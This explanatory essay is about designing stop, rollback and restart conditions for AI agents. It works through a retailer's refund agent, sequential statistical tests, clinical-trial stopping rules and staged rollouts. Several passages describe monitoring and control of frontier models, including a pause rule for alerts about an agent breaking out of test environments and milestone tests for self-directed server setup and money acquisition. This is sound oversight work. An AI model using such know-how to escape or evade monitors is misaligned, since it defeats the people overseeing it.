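If a condition states only that "we" will restrict the agent, no particular person is responsible for doing it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The retailer can manage with fewer people. The finance team measures, the finance director decides, and the head of customer service carries out the decision. This way, the person who wanted the agent doesn't decide whether to restrict it.

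The condition should also name a deputy, because the finance director will sometimes be on holiday. When an absent approver holds up changes to an agent, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending the rest to a backup. A condition for restricting an agent should have the opposite default, so that the permission narrows if neither the director nor the deputy answers.

The instruction "take appropriate action" leaves the hardest choice for the day of the emergency. Even "switch the agent off" is incomplete. OpenAI warns its customers that stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, and that an action may be finished before monitoring detects it. The retailer also has to say who deals with half-finished cases and who checks recent refunds for mistakes.

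The manual process has to work, too. AWS describes emergency instructions that nobody can open because they are stored on a system that failed along with the agent, and manual procedures that only one or two people know. It recommends a full practice run twice a year. Without practice, "staff approve every refund" may mean that one experienced employee has to approve 400 refunds a week.

If a condition sets no deadline, then the worse the fault, the more each day of delay costs. An agent with a 10% error rate loses this retailer about $900 a day, so a week spent scheduling a meeting costs more than $6,000.

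### If the measurement is missing or disputed

Measurements usually go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a clerk being ill. A rollback trigger that depends on the missing result doesn't fire, so the agent keeps running, and a manager who likes the agent has little reason to chase the result. Disputing a bad result also keeps the agent running until the dispute ends.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) includes a rule for uncertainty of this kind. When the company's most capable models use tools during training and testing, automated detectors inspect each model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams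 to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under this rule nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the activity stops. Staff who are 90% sure that an alert is false should still pause. That is the right choice if letting a real violation continue would cost more than nine times as much as a needless pause. In general, if q is the probability that the alert is real, H the cost of letting a real violation continue and C the cost of a needless pause, pausing is better when

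> qH > (1 − q)C

Stopping by default makes sense even when most alerts are false, because an agent breaking out of a test environment could do enormous damage, while a pause wastes some computing time. The deadline also removes the incentive to keep investigating in the hope that the problem will go away.

The rule has weaknesses as a reversal condition. It applies only to the highest-priority alerts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing something, so a dangerous activity could run for about an hour before anyone has to pause it. The company did not say who decides if the three teams disagree, or what evidence would let a paused activity resume. OpenAI wrote that responders are "expected" to pause, not "required" to as SecurityWeek reported, and it called the arrangement its "current implementation", which leaves it free to change the rule. Monitoring also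 adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. Even so, the rule is much more usable than a promise to investigate serious alerts promptly, because anyone who times the response can tell whether the teams followed it.

OpenAI had applied similar reasoning to a disputed capability earlier that month. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, the work could have continued under the weaker controls for another three weeks.

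A retailer can use a milder default when a result is late, because a full return to human approval costs it $10,000. It could first hold the agent's refunds in a queue for two days, which may make some customers impatient, and bring the staff back only if there is still no result.

### Restarting the agent and changing the rule

Without a restart condition, a stopped agent may stay off permanently because nobody is responsible for restarting it, or it may be restarted in the first quiet week with the same fault. The condition needs both the 1.5% threshold and evidence about the fault itself, because a low error rate in February is weak evidence that a fault that appears only during sales has been fixed.

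OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and only then restored limited access. The retailer could likewise add the cases that went wrong to the agent's tests.

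OpenAI's largest planned training run is a less clear example. The company held it back in August while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. OpenAI reported four days after resuming the run that it had done so on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In these announcements it did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because the evidence was sufficient or because the delay had become too costly.

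Conditions also need amending as people learn more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that developers' safety policies commonly provide for this. Without a rule for amendments, people can easily raise a threshold just before the agent crosses it. AWS puts changes to an agent's guardrails in its highest risk class, which requires approval from both the technical lead and the business owner. A reversal condition is a guardrail, so loosening it should require the same two approvals. The retailer can also prohibit loosening the condition while a trigger is met, and apply any change only to later refunds.

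Restricting an agent can be easier than loosening its restrictions. OpenAI had no test for the failures it saw in its long-running model, and it was still right to pause. The finance director should likewise be free to restrict the agent for a reason that nobody listed in advance. This gives the retailer some of the flexibility that defenders of discretion want, but only for restricting the agent, which limits the harm.

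### Rewriting three weak conditions

Suppose the same retailer has an agent that changes delivery addresses, and its approval ends with "We will reconsider if serious problems emerge." A usable version would be:

> If the courier's weekly report shows more than three parcels in four weeks sent to an address the customer did not ask for, the delivery manager must, by noon the next working day, limit the agent to suggesting address changes. The same applies if the report is two days late. The agent may change addresses again once the cause is fixed and staff have found no more than one error in 500 suggestions.

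Three parcels may be the wrong number, but a manager who thinks so can now argue for five, which nobody could do when the condition used the word "serious" instead of a number.

The second example is a refusal: "The agent will not order stock until the technology is mature." No one at the retailer decides when a technology is mature, so this would probably last until somebody senior lost patience with it. The retailer could write:

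> For twelve weeks, the agent drafts the warehouse's weekly order, and the buyer places the real one without seeing the draft. The purchasing director then compares both sets of orders with what customers bought. If the drafts would have left fewer products out of stock than the buyer's orders did, without leaving more unsold, the agent may place orders of up to $1,000 from the following Monday. If fewer than ten weeks of drafts exist, the refusal stands and the trial runs again.

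The third is "We will suspend the agent in the event of a major data breach." Here the harm has no agreed price, and the word "major" invites people to wait and see how many customers complain. A single event works better:

> If anyone reports that the agent has shown one customer another customer's address, orders or payment details, the engineer on duty must cut off the agent's access to customer records within 30 minutes, unless the engineer has established by then that the report is false. The security director may restore access after the cause is fixed and 1,000 attempts to reproduce the fault have failed.

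This will sometimes shut the agent down because of a confused customer, so the retailer should have enough staff on duty to answer customers without the agent.

### A decision record for the refund agent

The record below states the thresholds derived above as numbers of errors that a clerk can count. In a sample of 400 refunds, the 2.5% threshold is ten errors and the 1.5% threshold is six.

It also sets out what would justify raising the agent's limit to $500. A wrong refund could then cost $500, so the break-even error rate falls to $4 / $500, or 0.8%. If the change costs $2,000 and the retailer expects 2,000 refunds between $200 and $500, the change adds $1 per refund, so raising the limit saves money only if the error rate is below ($4 − $1) / $500, or 0.6%. That rate has to be measured on refunds of this size, because expensive products may have different return rules and attract more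 fraud. The six cyber agencies would probably urge caution, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From January 4, 2027, the agent may issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. It may not refuse a refund, and sends doubtful cases to staff. The permission ends on July 2, 2027, unless the finance director renews it. |
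| Belief | The agent applies the returns policy nearly as well as staff, saves $4 per refund, and can't lose more than $200 in one mistake. A version with a new model or new tools must pass the restart test on drafts before it replaces the current one. |
| Measurement | Each week, staff decide 100 of the agent's refunds afresh without seeing its answers. A refund is wrong if it went to the wrong person or if staff would have refused it or paid less. A duplicate doesn't count if the agent sent only one instruction. |
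| Thresholds and time windows | More than 10 wrong refunds among the latest 400 checked, or among all those checked so far if there are fewer. Separately, refunds totalling more than $6,000 in 24 hours, about twice the usual amount. |
| Data source | The payment company's records, which the agent can't edit. Finance draws the sample at random. |
| Who decides | The finance director, or the operations director if the finance director is away. |
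| Action and deadline | After more than 10 wrong refunds, staff approve every refund from 5 p.m. on the day finance reports the result, and finance reviews all refunds since the last acceptable check. Above $6,000, the payment system holds the agent's refunds at once. By noon the next working day, the finance director releases them or restores staff approval. Staff practise the manual process twice a year. |
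| Missing or disputed result | If finance has reported no result by noon on Tuesday, the payment system holds the agent's refunds. If there is still none by noon on Thursday, staff approve every refund. A dispute about a result does not delay any action. |
| Restart | Finance has identified the cause, the fault is fixed, and staff have found five or fewer errors in 400 drafts. The finance director then restores the permission within five working days. |
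| Wider powers | The limit rises to $500 if staff find two or fewer errors in 500 drafts of refunds between $200 and $500, and the agent has met no trigger for three months. The finance director and the head of technology must both sign, or give written reasons for refusing, within ten working days. |
| Amendments | The finance director may tighten these terms or restrict the agent at any time. Loosening them requires the head of technology's signature as well, applies only to later refunds, and may not happen while a trigger is met or a result is overdue. Finance keeps every earlier version. |

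## How much evidence should it take to trip a condition?

Under the refund agent's decision record, staff approval returns if a sample of 400 contains more than 10 wrong refunds, but the sample's error rate can differ from the agent's true rate by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 1.5%, which is good enough to keep, will exceed that limit about 4% of the time. If the true rate is 2.5%, the point at which stopping becomes worthwhile, the agent will stay within the limit about 58% of the time.

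### The two errors and what they cost

The retailer can mistakenly stop a sound agent (a false alarm) or keep a bad one (a miss). If it stops the agent after fewer errors, it will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and only a larger sample reduces both.

Researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls this figure arbitrary, though traditional, and advises setting it according to the consequences of being wrong. The earlier cost figures make that possible for the refund agent. Over 10,000 refunds, with a $10,000 cost of switching back to staff, the choices compare as follows:

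| True error rate | Keep the agent | Stop the agent | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Saves $10,000 | Costs $10,000 | $20,000, for stopping |
| 2.5% | Loses $10,000 | Costs $10,000 | Nothing |
| 3.5% | Loses $30,000 | Costs $10,000 | $20,000, for keeping |

The 58% miss rate at 2.5% is therefore less worrying than it looks, because the two choices cost the same there. At 3.5%, a miss is expensive, and each check has about a 17% chance of missing.

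The retailer should also consider how likely a fault was before it looked at the sample. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the agent's error rate has risen from 1.5% to 3.5%. Each mistake costs $20,000, so it should stop the agent only if the sample is at least nine times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Twelve errors in 400 just meet that standard, at 9.1 times as likely. Eleven errors are only 3.8 times as likely, which would be enough if the retailer had initially put the chance of a fault at 1 in 4.

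If keeping a bad agent cost ten times as much as stopping a sound one, the required ratio would fall from 9 to 0.9. The retailer should then stop the agent on suspicion alone, before checking any refunds.

### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

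> p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n tasks without a failure.

| Clean tasks | Failure rate ruled out | Time needed at 100 checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 1 week |
| 400 | Above 0.75% | 4 weeks |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 30 weeks |
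| 30,000 | Above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Almost 6 years |

Even a perfect week of 100 checks can't rule out an error rate of 2.5%.

When there have been some failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which that few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this exact method to certify the reliability of systems trained by trial and error. The refund agent's restart test allows five errors in 400 drafts, which gives an upper bound of 2.6%. An agent that passes is probably good enough to restart, but its true error rate could still be high enough that the retailer would want to stop it again.

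The condition for raising the agent's limit to $500 is weaker still. It allows two errors in 500 drafts, so an agent that gets 1% of large refunds wrong, losing $1 on each, would pass about one time in eight. Requiring 500 clean drafts would rule out an error rate above 0.6%, the most the retailer can accept, but an agent with an acceptable rate of 0.3% would then fail 78% of the time. To avoid both passing a bad agent and failing a good one, the retailer has to check more drafts.

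### Why checking every week raises false alarms

The 4% false alarm rate applies to a single check, but the retailer checks every week, and each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to cross the threshold. A six-month permission contains six separate four-week samples, which alone give a sound agent with a 1.5% error rate a 22% chance of a needless stop. The weekly checks on overlapping samples raise that chance further.

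Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the chance of a false finding grows with repeated looks at the data when researchers compare two equally good treatments at the usual 5% level. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and a false finding is certain if they never stop looking. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem in online experiments, where users watch a dashboard and can stop as soon as the result seems significant.

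The retailer does better to keep checking just as often and use a rule that accounts for the number of checks, because checking less often would let real faults run for longer.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for factory inspection that allows a decision after every item. For the refund agent, it compares two possibilities, that the true error rate is 1.5% and that it is 2.5%. The retailer keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

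> Each wrong refund adds ln(0.025 / 0.015) = 0.511
>
> Each correct refund adds ln(0.975 / 0.985) = −0.0102

A wrong refund raises the score because it is more likely from the worse agent. One wrong refund outweighs about 50 correct ones.

Suppose the retailer accepts a 5% chance of stopping an agent whose rate is 1.5%, and a 10% chance of keeping one whose rate is 2.5%. Wald's approximate boundaries are:

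> Stop the agent at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89
>
> Clear the agent at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

Between the boundaries the retailer goes on checking. At 2.89, the results so far are 18 times as likely from an agent with a 2.5% error rate as from one with a 1.5% rate. A finance clerk doesn't need the logarithms, because they translate into counts of errors:

| Refunds checked | Clear the agent at or below | Stop the agent at or above |
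|---|---|---|
| 100 | Too early | 8 errors |
| 200 | Too early | 10 errors |
| 400 | 3 errors | 14 errors |
| 800 | 11 errors | 22 errors |
| 1,200 | 19 errors | 30 errors |

The sequential test needs an average of about 840 refunds at either error rate, or a little over eight weeks at 100 a week. A fixed-sample test with the same two error chances needs about 1,600. The sequential test is slowest for agents with an error rate near 2%, averaging about 1,250 refunds, but a wrong decision matters relatively little at that rate.

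The decision record's rule stops the agent at 11 errors in 400, while Wald's test requires 14. The rule lets the retailer act sooner but causes more false alarms. That tradeoff may be sensible, but the retailer should make it knowingly.

Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents that should pass 90% of their tasks but may have fallen to 80%, with the same chances of a false alarm and a miss. It reports an average of 52 trials for an agent still at 90% and 34 for one that has fallen to 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the figure of 34 looks too low, but even 54 trials is about half what the fixed-size test needs.

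Wald's test ends with a decision, but the retailer wants to keep watching an agent it has cleared. To do that, it can reset the score to zero whenever the score would go negative, and stop the agent if the score rises above a set level. The reset prevents months of good results from hiding a new fault. This method is a standard control chart in manufacturing. Over a long enough period it will also produce a false alarm, so the retailer has to set the level according to how often it can tolerate one.

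More recent methods allow repeated checks without fixing two rates in advance. *Always Valid Inference* presents one for online experiments, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents. The method for agents deals with the chance that the next task will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen before. The classic estimate of that chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks. If 400 refunds have produced four kinds of mistake that each appeared once, there is roughly a 1% chance that the next refund brings a new kind. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter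 than a standard one that did not allow for repeated checks.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers face the same problem with higher stakes, since they may be giving patients a harmful treatment while they wait for more data. When Pocock surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 22 of the 38 trials he received answers about had no stopping rule, although researchers in most of them looked at the results along the way.

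Pocock solved this by applying the same stricter standard at every look. With five planned looks, a result must be significant at the 1.58% level instead of 5%. In one lymphoma trial, the difference at the fifth look met the 5% level but not the 1.58% level, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. O'Brien and Fleming proposed boundaries that start very strict and relax as data accumulate.

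The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses both. Its boundaries are in standard deviations from no difference:

| Share of the trial completed | Pocock, used for safety | O'Brien-Fleming type, used for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.37 | 4.33 |
| 50% | 2.37 | 2.96 |
| 75% | 2.36 | 2.36 |

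Stopping the trial early for harm can therefore require much weaker evidence than stopping it early for benefit. Similarly, the refund agent's record makes it easier to restrict the agent than to loosen its limits.

The choice of stopping boundary can change the decision. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a cancer trial using both the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock boundaries. At the second interim look, the trial would have continued under O'Brien-Fleming but ended under Pocock as unlikely to succeed.

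Most large trials give the interim results to a data monitoring committee whose members don't run the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state how independent the committee is, who will see interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. Pocock also recommended some secrecy, because doctors who see a promising early difference may change how they treat patients.

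The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, used such a committee in a trial of combined hormone pills. The trial gave 16,608 healthy women past menopause either the pills or a placebo to find out whether the hormones prevented heart disease. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the statisticians wrote the stopping rules. They asked committee members whether they would stop the trial if they saw various hypothetical results, then designed boundaries to fit the answers. A retailer could do the same with its finance director before choosing a threshold.

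The trial's plan had 15 interim analyses, one every six months. It used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries and required weaker evidence for harm than for benefit. The committee would discuss stopping for harm only if the results for at least one disease crossed its boundary and a combined index of serious illnesses and deaths also pointed towards harm. The index requirement kept the committee from ending the trial over one disease if the pills were preventing others.

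By early 2000 the women on hormones were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but no disease statistic had crossed its boundary. The committee had all participants warned in 2000 and again in 2001, and let the trial continue. In April 2002 the breast cancer statistic reached −3.19, past its boundary of −2.32, and the combined index also pointed to harm. The statisticians added two more months of data to check whether this was due to chance, and the breast cancer result still exceeded the boundary. On May 31 the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years early.

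*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) estimated that for every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more cases of heart disease, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. These differences are far too small for a doctor to notice among their own patients.

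The committee still had to use judgement alongside the rules. The designers had expected any early differences to be chance and gave them little weight, so the main statistic was slow to respond to the early heart disease. The committee also asked for an unweighted version. In a parallel trial of oestrogen alone, no boundary was crossed and the committee couldn't agree on whether to stop, but the government institute funding the trial stopped it in 2004 because of strokes.

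Stopping also did harm outside the trial. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, although the average participant was 63. According to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*, later research found that the risks had been overstated, and one of the initiative's lead researchers said there was growing recognition that too few women were getting treatment. The trial gave good grounds for not using these pills to prevent heart disease, but much weaker grounds for denying hormones to a woman of 50 with severe hot flushes. Similarly, an operator that stops an agent because of problems with one kind of task should check whether the evidence applies to its other tasks.

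### Why these calculations fail for agents

The rule of three and Wald's test assume that each task is an independent draw from the same process. Agents' errors are often not independent, because thousands of copies run on one model and make the same mistake. Suppose the retailer's 400 sampled refunds come in 40 groups of ten, each covered by one promotion, and the agent gets either every refund in a group right or every one wrong. The retailer then has only 40 independent observations, so a sample with no errors rules out error rates above about 7%, rather than above 0.75%.

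Correlation can also defeat a plan that relies on an agent being unlikely to complete several dangerous steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at each of two dangerous steps 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes both in 1 of 10,000 attempts. But if the same hidden condition determines success at both, it completes them in 1 of 100. Testing each step separately would show a 1% success rate in both cases.

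Some newer tests need a weaker assumption. The one in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) bounds the average chance of failure at the next task, given everything that has happened so far. It doesn't require tasks to be independent, so correlated failures don't invalidate the calculation, but it still covers only the conditions in which the agent has operated.

Those conditions change. Customers return different things after Christmas, and a fraudster who finds a weakness will exploit it again. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses methods that separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, so that an operator doesn't intervene every time its customers behave differently. It also deals with true outcomes that arrive late, as they may with refunds. If a customer notices a missing refund only on next month's bank statement, the error rate measured this week is too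 low.

A model update is worse because it resets the count of checked refunds. If the supplier changes the model every quarter, the retailer can check about 1,300 refunds per version. Even if it found no errors, it could show only that a version's failure rate is below 0.23%, not that it is below 1 in 10,000.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, show how to keep part of the old evidence. The operator runs the new model on recorded cases. Where it takes the same actions as the old one, the recorded outcome still applies, and new testing can concentrate on the cases where its actions differ. But this works only if nothing else has changed. If the supplier alters a model without changing its name, the operator may keep adding results to a record that should have been restarted. The retailer should therefore require notice of every model change or stay on a fixed version.

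For catastrophic harms, even an unchanging agent and independent tasks would not help, since the first failure would already be too late.

### Counting near misses and precursors

A precursor is a more common event that comes before the harm. A near miss is a precursor that would have led to harm if not for a safeguard or luck. Both let an operator act before anyone is harmed, and they supply evidence much faster than harms do.

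Suppose the retailer's agent sometimes tries to open the wrong customer's record, and an access control blocks 99% of these attempts. To rule out a leak rate above 1 in 100,000 directly, the retailer would need 300,000 clean tasks. If it counts attempts, 3,000 tasks without one rule out an attempt rate above 1 in 1,000, and so a leak rate above 1 in 100,000. The condition could be:

> If the access control blocks the agent from another customer's record twice in one week, the engineer on duty must remove the agent's access to customer records that day, even if no information has reached a customer.

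The saving in tasks depends on the control blocking 99% of attempts. If it blocks only 90%, the same 3,000 tasks rule out only a leak rate above 1 in 10,000. A leak through a route the control doesn't cover would leave no blocked attempt to count. The retailer therefore has to test the control separately and should keep the existing trigger for actual leaks.

Early warning signs can also appear within a single task. *E-valuator* (2025) uses an automated checker's scores for each step of an agent's work to test, after every step, whether the final answer is likely to be wrong. It limits how often runs that would have succeeded are flagged. An operator could use it to stop a doubtful refund before the money is sent, and treat a rise in flagged runs as an early sign that the agent is getting worse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring whether an agent's confidence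 matches its accuracy, because average benchmark scores don't show whether it can recognise when to hand a case to a person.

For dangerous abilities, developers look for precursors by dividing a task into milestones. An agent that can't yet set up its own servers and acquire money without help might manage one of the steps. Testers start it from a prepared state before each milestone and record whether it gets through. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what a record with no successes can prove. With four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails:

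| After each failure | Attempts for which the risk of completing the task stays at or below 1% |
|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the beginning | 169 |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 |

Both figures hold at 97.5% confidence. An agent that keeps its progress needs to succeed only once at each milestone, while one that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row. Ten failures per milestone may therefore be reassuring about an agent that starts over, but they are weak evidence about one that saves its work and can try hundreds of times. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared states, which the test can't establish.

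A developer could make the first success at any milestone a trigger for stricter monitoring, and success at most of them a trigger for stronger safeguards. Some of these alarms will be unnecessary, since an agent may pass three milestones and never pass the fourth. A lower trigger will produce more unnecessary alarms, so the response to an early milestone should require little effort or expense.

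### When "we cannot rule it out" is enough

A developer can require evidence that a model is dangerous before acting, or evidence that it is safe before proceeding. Under the second standard, missing evidence counts against the model. OpenAI used a trigger of this kind, "we cannot rule it out," when it tightened security around Astra.

Requiring strong evidence that an agent is safe before keeping it is usually too expensive for ordinary harms. Suppose the retailer kept the refund agent only when it was 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.5%. It could then accept at most four errors in a sample of 400. A sound agent with a 1.5% error rate would fail this test 72% of the time, compared with 4% under the existing rule. The retailer would pay for a lot of unnecessary staff work to avoid modest losses.

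But when the potential harm is catastrophic, delay can be justified even after a model passes its tests. In an invented example, a month's delay costs a developer $50 million and gives it time to add safeguards, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cost the world $10 billion. Delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.5%. Suppose experts put that chance at 5% before testing, and the tests miss a real danger one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.52%, just enough to justify the delay. If the experts had started at 1%, the chance would fall to 0.1%, and the developer should go ahead with the release.

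The test result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the experts' starting estimate and the quality of the tests. People who disagree about "cannot rule it out" are often disagreeing about these two figures, so the developer should write both down before seeing the results.

Requiring proof of safety also affects how thoroughly developers test. A developer in a hurry has a reason to run few tests if it can go ahead with a model whenever nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Having to rule out the danger first gives the developer a reason to build better tests. But no finite set of tests can reduce a risk to zero, so an opponent of the model could always claim that the danger hasn't been ruled out. Delay also hurts people outside the company, such as hospitals waiting for a useful tool or software teams that need the model to find security flaws in their own code.

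"Cannot rule it out" is a reasonable trigger when the possible harm greatly exceeds what would be lost by waiting, there is a specific account of how the harm could happen, and further tests or safeguards could settle the matter. The trigger also needs a stated level of proof, because "We cannot rule out that the agent will leak customer data" will always be true. A testable version is "We cannot show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 task in 1,000 includes an attempt to open the wrong record," which stops being true after about 3,000 independent tasks without such an attempt.

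## How does a staged rollout use these conditions?

Under the decision record, the refund agent's permission starts on January 4, so the retailer needs evidence before then that the agent is good enough. A staged rollout provides that evidence by giving the agent more power in steps, with a promotion gate before each step and a rollback trigger after it.

For a retailer with 400 refunds a week, the stages could look like this:

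| Stage | Question to settle | Promotion gate | Rollback trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without effect | Does the agent make the right decisions? | Five or fewer errors in 400 drafts | The agent changes any real record. Engineers disconnect its tools. |
| Acting with approval | Do its actions work, and do staff catch its mistakes? | Five or fewer errors in 400 proposals, and staff catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | More than 10 errors in 400. The agent goes back to drafting. |
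| Acting alone on a quarter of refunds | What goes wrong when nobody looks first? | Five or fewer errors in 400 refunds, and a successful rollback drill | More than 10 errors in 400, or over $1,500 paid in a day. Staff approve every refund. |
| General use | Does the performance last? | The separate test for a $500 limit | The triggers in the decision record |

Engineers call the first stage shadow mode. The agent works on real requests, but staff decide each one without seeing its answer. This is safe but a little artificial. If the agent asks for a photo of the damage, the customer never receives the request, so nobody learns what the agent would have done with the photo.

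In the second stage, staff may stop reading what they approve. The retailer can measure this by mixing in 20 deliberately wrong proposals, with the payments disabled. If staff approve eight of them, they are catching only 60% of errors. So if they reject 1% of the agent's real proposals, its true error rate is probably closer to 1.7%.

In the third stage, the retailer should pick the agent's cases at random. If staff give it the easy ones, a good result is little evidence that it can handle the others.

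Giving the agent a smaller share of refunds limits losses mainly when mistakes come to light late. Suppose the agent has a 10% error rate and staff check every refund it issues. They will find the eleventh error after about 110 refunds, by which time the retailer has lost about $1,760. The loss is the same whether the agent handles a quarter of refunds or a twentieth, but with the smaller share it takes more than five weeks to find the eleventh error instead of one. If customers notice missing refunds only on the next month's bank statement, the agent will have handled about 400 refunds by then with a quarter share, or 80 with a twentieth.

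At 100 checks a week, the first three stages take 12 weeks. If every model update restarted the sequence, a retailer whose supplier updates the model each quarter would get only about one week of general use between restarts. It makes more sense to repeat only the drafting stage after an update, as in the decision record, and save the full sequence for new powers.

### A month without complaints

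Managers often promote an agent because it has run for a month and nobody has complained. Suppose the agent handles ten refunds a week and gets 5% wrong, which costs the retailer $6 per refund on average. If one wrong refund in ten leads to a complaint, the agent has an 82% chance of going four weeks without a complaint. A flawless agent is only 1.2 times as likely to do so.

Many wrong refunds also favour the customer, who has no reason to report them. A gate should therefore count checked cases. The stage should still last long enough to cover different conditions, because an agent that has never worked through a sale might handle one badly. The retailer could require 400 checked refunds, at least 50 of them from a sale.

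### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has a state office that can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, to find out whether the rule needs changing. One of its pilots lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

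The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes physician review that loosens in three stages. Two independent physicians approve every prescription at first, then physicians review prescriptions weekly, and finally they audit at least 10% each month. The frequency of review matters for a rollback trigger because a monthly audit can leave a fault running for weeks longer than a daily review.

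According to the FAQ, a company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time "across hundreds of cases" and the system has missed no hard stops. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. If the first stage covers only 100 patients, it's unclear how it would produce hundreds of cases.

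The state relies on single events to reverse the progression. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every prescription. The company must report such an event within 24 hours. This is a proper reversal condition, with a trigger, an action and a reporting deadline. But the FAQ gives no error rate that would halt or reverse the pilot. The share of prescriptions that physicians agree with could fall from 97% to 85% without any of those three events happening, as long as no patient was seriously hurt. With acne creams, that is quite a likely way for the system to get worse.

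The state could still act. Companies report agreement rates to it, and it may end a pilot at any time for any reason. That is discretion, with the weaknesses described earlier. A numerical trigger would be easy to add:

> If physicians disagree with six or more prescriptions in a monthly sample of 50, physicians approve every prescription from the next working day.

A system with 95% agreement would set this off by chance in about 4% of months, while one that had fallen to 85% would set it off in 78% of months.

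The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is the signed contract that binds Nolla. It requires the company to follow a safety protocol attached as a schedule, which is a better source for the exact terms than the FAQ or the press. All the parties must sign any change to the protocol, so Nolla cannot loosen its own conditions alone partway through the rollout.

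### What 100 cases can show

If physicians agreed with the AI on all of the first 100 patients, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The 95% gate allows five disagreements in those 100, and with five the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the state judged systems on 100 cases, one with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail the gate about 21% of the time, and one with a rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time. With 400 cases, these chances fall to about 13% and 1%, so the FAQ's "hundreds" of cases is a much better standard.

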